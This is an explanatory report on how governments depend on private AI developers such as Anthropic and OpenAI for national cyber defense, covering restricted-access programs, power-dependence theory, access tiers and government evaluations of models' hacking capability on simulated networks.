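# State Dependence on Private AI Firms for National Cyber Defense

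## What does it mean for a state to depend on an AI company for cyber defense?

Cyber defense means keeping intruders out of computer networks and keeping those networks running during an attack. Governments have long bought part of it from private firms. Since about 2024 they have also been able to buy access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can find flaws in large bodies of code that an attacker could use. Only a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train these models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Within the limits of the law, these developers decide who may use their models and on what terms. A state that relies on one of these models for its defense therefore depends on a firm it does not own, and often on a foreign government that has power over that firm.

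### Who defends a country's networks

Several bodies share the work of national cyber defense. In the United States, the National Security Agency supplies foreign signals intelligence (what analysts can learn from other countries' communications) and protects National Security Systems, the government's most sensitive networks (NSA 2026). US Cyber Command, a military command whose head also runs the NSA, defends the armed forces' networks and, according to the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, critical infrastructure too. Civilian agencies handle their own security from day to day, with strategic support from the White House budget office and operational support from the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Cybersecurity*. That department also houses the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA),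 which coordinates protection across 16 sectors of the economy. On the military side alone, *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted almost 440 organizations with about 61,000 personnel and over 9,500 contractors. In Britain, by contrast, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises hospitals and companies as well as ministries, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

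A state buys through many agencies, which can disagree about a supplier. Elly Rostoum of the policy institute CEPA noted in 2026 that the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems.

Private companies own much of what these bodies want to protect, including a large part of the power grid, the banking system and the hospitals. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that federal plans therefore often depend on whether owners are willing and able to spend money and report break-ins. Officials commonly put the private share at 85 percent, but the R Street Institute's *Is It Really 85 Percent?* traced that figure through two decades of speeches and official documents and found no survey or census behind it, only agencies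 citing one another. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, a think tank study, gives a range of 50 to 85 percent depending on the sector, and the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure* quotes a CISA estimate of more than 80 percent for energy. Many sectors can fairly be called mostly private, but nobody seems to have a sound figure for all of them together.

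Foreign states still attack these private systems. In a lecture reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed states were linked to about three quarters of them.

### How a flaw becomes a patch or a break-in

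A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. For example, a login page might accept a password that is too long and run the extra characters as commands. People find these flaws by reading code or by feeding a program malformed input until it crashes, and AI models can now do either for them. The finder may be the software's maker, an outside researcher, an intelligence agency or a criminal.

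A well-meaning finder reports the flaw privately to the maker. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), co-written with the NSA and British, Dutch and Japanese bodies, sets out the steps that follow. The maker acknowledges the report, preferably within two or three business days, judges how dangerous the flaw is, writes a fix (a patch) and lets the finder check it. It then publishes an advisory with a CVE number, a standard identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Until then, the people involved keep the flaw secret under an embargo. CERT Coordination Center's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* summarizes the process as the finder repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell. CISA warns that long embargoes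 are risky because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and a leak becomes more likely as more people learn of it.

Publishing a flaw starts a race between attackers and defenders, because a patch protects only the machines that have installed it. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reported figures from the security firm Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Attackers took an average of three days to exploit a serious flaw after its disclosure, and 34 of the 43 newly exploited flaws that Rapid7 tracked required neither a login nor any mistake by a user. Defenders are much slower. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, gave a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days for the rest. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable,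 since Rapid7 counted only flaws that attackers did exploit and Moody's used data from February 2026, but the gap between three days and 87 is too wide for those differences to explain.

So far, AI has changed how people find security flaws more than how they exploit them. Only 8 percent of the threat reporting that Rapid7 tracked described AI as a working part of an attack. Finding many more flaws helps a defender only as fast as its staff can fix them.

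### Hosted models and held weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier developers mostly keep the file to themselves and sell hosted access. The customer sends text or code over a network to machines owned by the developer or a cloud company, which send back an answer. The supplier can swap in a new version overnight, add a filter that blocks certain requests, cut the customer's quota or close the account. The customer may not notice a new version or filter until the results change. A security agency that sends out code for checking may also be sending the code of its own defenses.

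The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, also called parameters, so anyone with the necessary machines can run it independently of its maker. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of cyber security and national AI capability, cites models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes substantial hardware. The maker cannot change or switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computers, but that copy also stays the same while attackers' tools improve. In a third, intermediate arrangement, a developer installs a closed model on machines that the government runs. The government then controls whether the present version keeps running, but must still bargain for the next one.

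### Dependence, exit and leverage

In everyday speech a government depends on any firm it buys from. The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the word a sharper sense. Power, argued Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, belongs to the relation between two parties, so that calling someone powerful means nothing until one adds over whom. A's dependence on B rises with how much A cares about goals that B can help or hinder. It falls with how easily A can reach those goals elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. Emerson then set the two equal, once for each direction:

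P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

In Emerson's theory, a developer's power over a government equals the government's dependence on the developer. The government also has power over the developer, which may need its contracts, permits and goodwill. The difference between the two is the power advantage. When they are equal, the advantage is zero, but neither side is free, because each can still do the other great harm. Emerson also treated power as a potential that shows only when someone makes an unwelcome demand, so years of untroubled service are poor evidence that a developer has no power over the government it supplies.

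In this scheme, the weaker side can restore the balance in four ways. It can care less about what the stronger side provides, find other sources, give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, or close off the stronger side's alternatives, usually by joining with others in the same position. For a government, these might mean relying less on AI scanning, paying for a second supplier, becoming a more valuable customer to the developer, or bargaining together with allies.

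In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that an unhappy customer can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. The possibility of exit makes a supplier listen to complaints, although fewer customers complain when leaving is easy. A government that cannot leave its supplier has to rely on voice and on legal powers that ordinary customers lack.

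Emerson deliberately offered no single way to measure his terms, so they need defining for this subject. Dependence here means how much defensive capability a state would lose if a supplier stopped, given the alternatives and the time needed to switch. Leverage means what one side can credibly threaten to withhold or impose, weighed against what it would lose by doing so. A state can depend heavily on a supplier that has little leverage over it. For example, a developer able to shut down an agency's scanning tomorrow has little leverage if the shutdown would lose it every other government contract. CEPA's Rostoum argues that AI companies, unlike defense contractors or telecom firms, hold something democratic governments need and cannot "credibly threaten to do without". The NSA's reported use of Mythos supports the part about need, but it provides much less evidence about what Anthropic would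 lose in a break, which is the other half of Emerson's pair of equations.

### Five tests

Whether a particular state depends on a particular company comes down to five questions.

1. How important is the capability? Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks seen so far used familiar openings such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. An agency that takes 87 days to install a patch may lose little if its flaw-finding model disappears for a month. The same authors expect the exposure to grow as models improve.

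2. What alternatives exist? Another frontier model, an open-weight model, older scanning software and human analysts are all candidates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body whose estimate Poireault cites, put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, down from six to ten. An alternative counts only if the agency may lawfully use it and has tried it on real work.

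3. How long does switching take? Staff have to clear the new product for sensitive data, connect it to their systems and learn which of its alarms are false. A supplier that knows how much effort its customer has sunk into the old connection can ask for better terms, a problem economists call hold-up.

4. Who can alter or stop the product remotely? With hosted access the supplier can, and so can any government able to give the supplier orders. With held weights, nobody outside can.

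5. Who learns important facts first? A developer whose model turns up a flaw in widely used software knows about it before the owners of that software do, and perhaps before any government. A short head start can be worth a lot. The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted a programmer whose AI agents had found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the public patch. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that even a vague hint can now give a secret away.

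### A worked example

Suppose an agency uses one hosted model to scan 400 code repositories (where programs' code is stored) each week. The supplier stops providing the model, and bringing in a replacement takes six weeks. For each of those six weeks, the number of missed scans is 400 minus the number the fallback completes.

| Arrangement | Scans per week during the gap | Length of gap | Scans missed |
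|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0 | 6 weeks | 2,400 |
| Weaker fallback model | 250 | 6 weeks | 900 |
| Equal second supplier, ready in a day | 0 | 1 day | about 57 |

The backlog remains after the replacement arrives. If the replacement can handle 500 scans a week, the agency has 100 to spare for clearing it, which takes 24 weeks in the first row and nine in the second. Counting scans also understates the loss when the fallback model is weaker. If it catches only 60 flaws for every 100 that the old model caught, its 250 weekly scans are equivalent to 150 by the old model, and the loss is closer to 1,500 scans than to 900.

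If the supplier demands a higher price, an agency without a fallback has to weigh the increase against 2,400 missed scans. With a fallback, it weighs the increase against 900 missed scans, or perhaps 1,500. The fallback weakens the supplier's hold on the agency even though the supplier and its product have not changed.

The agency in the last row buys the service but does not depend on it much. It may pay the same bill for the same service, but it can leave by tomorrow. A government can also depend on a developer with which it has never signed a contract. If its country's electricity companies use that developer's model to guard the grid and lose access to it, the government will still suffer.

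### The company and the state behind it

The example so far assumes that the supplier stops for its own reasons, such as a price dispute, a bankruptcy or a change in its rules. The supplier's host state, meaning the state whose law governs it, can also interrupt the service. For frontier developers, the host state is in practice the United States or China. Woodward and Rogoyski call these two the producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states. In June 2026, a US export control order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers.

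Protecting against dependence on a host state requires a different kind of fallback. Suppose the agency in the example belongs to a European government and its weaker fallback comes from a second American developer. If the agency falls out with the first company, the fallback still works and the loss stays at 900 scans. If the US government issues an order covering both companies, the agency loses the fallback too, and the loss returns to 2,400. A Chinese open-weight model on the agency's own machines would keep running despite such an order, but the Chinese government could still restrict later models.

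## How did AI companies become suppliers of national cyber defense?

Anthropic was already selling general-purpose models to American security agencies when, in April 2026, it announced one that it judged too dangerous for general release and offered it only to a limited set of users. This is called a restricted access program, in which a developer gives a cyber-capable model only to approved organizations. By October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were running large restricted access programs and offering subsidized help to American states and utilities.

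### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic built Project Glasswing around a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the model found nearly all of them without human steering. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had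 fixed all three problems by the time Anthropic described them.

Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability at coding and reasoning, which its commercial customers pay for anyway. Attackers could use the same skills, and the company said it did not yet have filters good enough to block the most dangerous outputs. It expected rivals to catch up soon, and it intended Glasswing to give defenders a head start.

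Eleven outside organizations joined as launch partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the new total was about 200 and that Anthropic declined to name the added organizations. A government therefore could not tell from public information which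 of its country's utilities were using the model.

Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits to cover much of the early work, or about $2 million each if the first 50 or so participants shared it equally. Afterward, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text, often a short word or part of one) that the model read, and $125 for every million it wrote. If scanning one code repository meant reading 10 million tokens and writing 2 million, the scan would cost $500, half for reading and half for writing. The agency in the earlier example, with 400 repositories to scan each week, would pay $200,000 a week, or a little over $10 million a year. A national agency could probably afford that, but a town's water company could not.

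### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft offer

OpenAI had started its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. A week after Anthropic's announcement, it said it would extend the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyze compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI proposed to admit people by checking their identity against fixed criteria, automatically where possible. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads as a criticism of Glasswing, although OpenAI did not name it.

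By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated them with one publicly known software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write working attack code for the flaw and offered safer help, such as a tool to check which version of the software was running. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack code and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but would not use the code against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, would also attack a live target. OpenAI said this first preview was meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable.

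Anthropic moved toward the same design over the summer. It released Claude Fable 5, which made the underlying model widely available but blocked cyber work that could be used for attack as well as defense. In August, it began putting Mythos 5 inside security products, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot give the model instructions. A defender's access now depends heavily on which filters the supplier applies to the defender's account.

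Google and Microsoft are large technology suppliers that are also customers and distributors of Anthropic's models. Both were Glasswing launch partners, and both sell access to Mythos through their clouds, as Amazon does. Google also trains its own frontier models. *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (Axios, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon for the use of its Gemini models in classified operations. An agency that reaches Mythos through Microsoft's cloud still needs Anthropic's approval, so changing cloud companies does not end its dependence on Anthropic.

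### Who decides on admission

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme, which had given vetted security teams looser filters on its less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company vets users because its generally available models block most cyber work, so serious defenders need an exemption. The company's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, lists three tiers.

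| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code | Organizations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations only | Up to 25 | None |

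A government red team applying for the middle tier must name its team and leader, give its size, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also show competence, for example through professional certificates or a redacted test report. A state's own testers must therefore give a private company much the same documents as a commercial testing firm would.

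Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw anyone's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also requires most members to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. Unless an agency is exempt, Anthropic will hold a record of which systems the agency was checking.

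### An uneven pattern inside the US government

Anthropic named no federal agencies among its partners in April, but some had access to Mythos Preview within weeks. Axios' *Scoop*, an April report based on two unnamed sources, said that the NSA was using the model and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reportedly been testing it. The center had already tested the safeguards on earlier Anthropic models under a standing agreement, which the company described in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CISA had received a briefing but not the model.

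CISA was in poor shape to use the model. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that buyouts and budget cuts had cost the agency roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025. The president's next budget proposed cutting up to another $707 million and 766 more posts. By late May the acting director was telling staff of plans to hire, a sign of a reversal. It is unclear whether the turmoil delayed CISA's access. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military use of its models cannot fully explain the delay, because the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, got the model anyway.

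Civilian agencies waited while the White House negotiated wider access to the Mythos model. In June, officials discussed making CISA the hub for Mythos scans across federal networks, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). Also in June, Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reported that agency technology chiefs did not know how they were supposed to get or use the model. CISA received full access around June 10, about two months after the launch. A week later, it still had no clear guidance, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

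US Cyber Command took another approach. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios in the spring that the command was building systems that let operators swap one company's model for another's. He said they should even be able to use an open-source Chinese model if they wanted one, and described the policy as "no politics". If it works, the command would be less dependent by two of the tests, the availability of alternatives and the time needed to switch. But the command was still running pilots, and the ability to switch is of little help in replacing Mythos if no other model is as good.

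### What the agencies use the models for

Most organizations with access to Mythos in the spring were using it to look for weaknesses in their own networks, according to Axios, and the government's known uses are mostly of that kind. *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on three unnamed people, that CISA was running the model over government code repositories to find flaws that spies or criminals could exploit. CPO Magazine added that the team that stages practice attacks on other agencies was doing the work and had already found a "large number" of flaws. The names of the agencies it checked and the share of flaws they had fixed are not public.

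Cyber Command plans both offensive and defensive uses, and Anthropic's models are also used for work unrelated to network defense. In February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among the uses. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also claimed that the company was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks.

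In June, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had described Mythos breaking into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The remark spread quickly online after The Economist repeated it. The magazine's defense editor then posted that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was an authorized red-team exercise on internal networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports both versions.

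The correction rests on one unnamed official, but it fits what else is known about the NSA's use of the model, and Warner's words do not rule out a test. It dispels the idea of a model operating uncontrolled in secret systems, but it does not show that Mythos performed badly in the test. Nobody has published how many systems the testers tried, what access they started with, or how human testers would have done in the same time, so the remark is weak evidence of how much the NSA would lose without the model.

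The official also said that the NSA's red teams had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing and lost their authority to use it when Washington restricted the export of Anthropic's newest models in June. Defense One's other source thought the NSA might keep earlier versions under separate arrangements. If the official was right, an important part of the agency's testing depended on its membership in a company's program.

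### From a pilot to standing programs

StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reported that in June Anthropic pledged up to $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and that smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each. At Mythos prices, and with the assumptions used above, $100,000 would buy 200 repository scans, or more with a cheaper model.

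On August 27, over 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter on AI and cyber defense. *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reported its central claim that defenders have a short "defenders' window" to fix old weaknesses before AI-assisted attacks become more widespread and complex. The signatories wanted governments to coordinate defense across borders and pay to protect essential services that lack money or staff. Many signatories would earn money from that spending, which is a reason to treat the letter partly as a sales pitch, though its warning may still be right. The letter also listed duties for frontier developers, including giving defenders their most capable models to respond to attacks during major incidents, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*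 (2026). Such access could help an agency in a crisis, but the open letter gives it no legal means to enforce the promise.

A week later OpenAI committed $1 billion to what it called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, in the form of subsidized access to models, training, technical support and partnerships. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) described a companion program for American local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks, along with a pilot to train state and local defenders.

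Anthropic followed on October 8 with its Cyber Mission, which it called a long-term commitment. One part, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, gives models, engineers and threat research to the people who protect operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. The program starts with a small group of providers, and outside firms do much of the work. CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) named firms including Accenture, Booz Allen, CrowdStrike, Dragos and Rockwell Automation, and reported that Anthropic had offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states. A second part of the Cyber Mission gives open-source projects free scans, which arrive faster than reviewed reports but may contain mistakes.

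Anthropic said Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated critical or high severity. The company thought the true impact was at least five times higher because the figures came from a survey of a limited number of partners, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Yet when it launched the Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It had said in June that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws. That may be why the newer programs come with engineers, training and outside firms, and customers may find these harder to replace than a model.

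### Why the supply came from companies

Private investment is the clearest cause. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* reported that Anthropic had raised $65 billion and reached a valuation close to $1 trillion. Investors were funding general models that also turned out to be very good at finding software flaws, so governments could buy that ability without funding the research. AI companies are also offering defenders sums that are large by public standards. OpenAI's $1 billion offer is more than the $707 million that the White House wanted to cut from CISA, although it includes access to OpenAI's own product, valued at prices OpenAI sets.

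Staff shortages are another constraint. Local governments and utilities have long lacked people to review old code, and CISA lost many of its staff just as AI models improved. The models can do some of the code review, but they are less help to a water company where nobody understands both the pumps and the network. Axios noted that OpenAI's plan would not solve that shortage.

Computing power still matters after a model is trained. OpenAI observed in April that users were getting stronger cyber skills from existing models by giving them more computing time. An agency with a copy of the weights but few machines would therefore get less from the model than the developer's best customers do. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host Mythos, already have the machines.

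Government buying is also slow. Cyber Command got its first dedicated AI budget in 2026, after years of preparation in the Pentagon and Congress. Between April and October of that year, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and then 5.1. An agency that took even a year to buy would have been choosing among models its supplier had since replaced. Credits and company-run programs are quicker, particularly for a town that would otherwise need to find the money first. But that speed means users may come to rely on a service before anyone has negotiated what happens if it stops.

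### Partnership, or regulation by companies

Kertai and Castro (2026) wrote *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. They argue that federal policy has concentrated on securing AI systems and done little about AI attacks on other systems. In their view, attackers will use AI whether or not water and power companies do, and those companies cannot keep up alone. They want agencies and developers to test models together against realistic attacks, share early warning of new techniques, and keep common security standards up to date. They also want Congress to create a one-time $500 million program of matching credits for finding and fixing flaws in critical systems.

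The paper's argument is strongest on speed, because a model can find a flaw in an afternoon and attackers could exploit it before a procurement cycle ends. The paper does not discuss what an operator should do if its chosen developer withdraws, raises its prices or falls out with the government. Matching credits would expose more operators to these risks unless Congress also required a tested second supplier.

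CEPA's Rostoum objects that Anthropic is "behaving like a regulator" by choosing who gets Mythos and who hears about the flaws it finds. Defense contractors build to a government's specification under strict procurement rules, while frontier developers build first and then set the conditions of use themselves. Rostoum does not accuse the developers of grabbing power, because agencies adopted the models faster than anyone built oversight and somebody had to set those conditions.

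The White House was involved throughout, however. It opposed Anthropic's plans to admit more organizations in the spring, citing security risks, and Anthropic said that the June expansion followed weeks of work with the US government. OpenAI's identity checks are also a limited alternative, because OpenAI wrote the criteria and can change them. Rostoum's description now best fits the lower two tiers of Anthropic's program, where the published procedure gives no government a part in deciding which hospitals, power companies or foreign ministries count as defenders.

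## Do defenders need the newest models?

When a developer withholds its newest model, a defender loses only the difference in capability between that model and the best one it can still use. The worked example above assumed such a difference. British and American government testers have compared real models, mostly on attack skills, because a successful attack is easy to score. There is less evidence from defensive work, and it suggests a smaller difference for most tasks.

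### The best open-weight model against the best closed ones

Open-weight models are a useful yardstick because no supplier can withdraw them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, within a week of its release in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

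The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, with partial credit for progress. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the strongest open-weight model in June and scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

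The second test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

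The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capability. A hospital or ministry using the same models on ordinary terms gets less help with this work because filters block much of it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the work. For a defender outside the restricted access programs, the gap is therefore smaller in practice than in the tests, and Kimi K3 may be the more useful model for work that the filters block. The samples were also small, and Kimi K3's overall rating rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way in.

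Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reached a similar result with different tests. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long tasks, but it had no verified successes on FrontierCyber, a harder set of tests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag of four to seven months mentioned earlier by matching each open model to the older closed model it most resembled in performance. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. According to Signal and Syntax, CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier across security and several other fields. AISI estimated a lag of only five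 months for the same model on its short security tasks.

The open models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### How much a few months are worth

In March 2026 Britain's NCSC reported on 18 months of progress by public models at attacking a realistic simulated company network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the best model at the start made almost no progress, while the best in early 2026 completed more than half the attack and nearly six times as many steps. That rate amounts to doubling about every seven months. A full attempt with the newer model cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, and the NCSC thought the models' activity was noisy and fairly easy to detect.

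Models soon passed those limits. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. According to AISI, a later version completed it in six of ten attempts, and a second network that no model had solved before in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports another AISI measure, the length of security task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In February, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

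AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network had stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier ones, no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models got through in every run they completed, without human help, and that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the figures.

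| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI again tested with safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A company with alert staff would be harder to break into. The comparison between the models is more reliable than the absolute result, because Sol failed every attempt on the same range.

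GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's latest model at the end of June, never succeeded at this task, while GPT-6 Astra, which followed about three months later in September, always did. A lag of four to seven months can therefore mean a slightly worse result on one task and complete failure on another. If open-weight models kept to that lag, one would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. However, AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

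Benchmarks also become less reliable as they age. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, though the test setups may have differed. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, GPT-6 Astra scored only 39 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen descriptions of the older ones in training. Either way, the perfect score overstates how much the model would help a defender with new flaws.

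### What defenders have achieved with AI

AI systems produced useful defensive results well before Mythos. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched open-source software for flaws and wrote patches without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. The teams combined language models with older methods, such as feeding programs malformed input.

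Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for flaws in widely used software, also dates from this period. In July 2025 Google said its agent had found a flaw in SQLite, a database built into most phones and browsers, that attackers already knew about and were about to use. Both projects used models from 2025 or earlier. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matches closed models from early 2026 on short security tasks, so a team could probably build similar systems today with an open-weight model.

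A British trial is more informative about ordinary government work. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine public bodies used frontier models to scan government code that was already public. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. The departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. The fees exclude staff time, and other controls already covered some of the weaknesses.

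The teams got their best results by splitting the work into small stages, with one stage checking another and a person reviewing anything important. One team ran conventional scanners first and had the model investigate what they flagged. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it, and that many frontier and near-frontier models performed similarly at scanning code. The teams' work was not a controlled experiment, since each team built its own tools, but AISI's research also suggested this.

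In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI tested models on a test copy of its own cloud systems. Every model the staff tried found something worth fixing, but the most capable ones also put together the most serious flaws. The most dangerous discovery required combining five separate steps. A frontier model with strong cyber skills found it for under £150, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The two-week project cost less than £1,000 in model fees.

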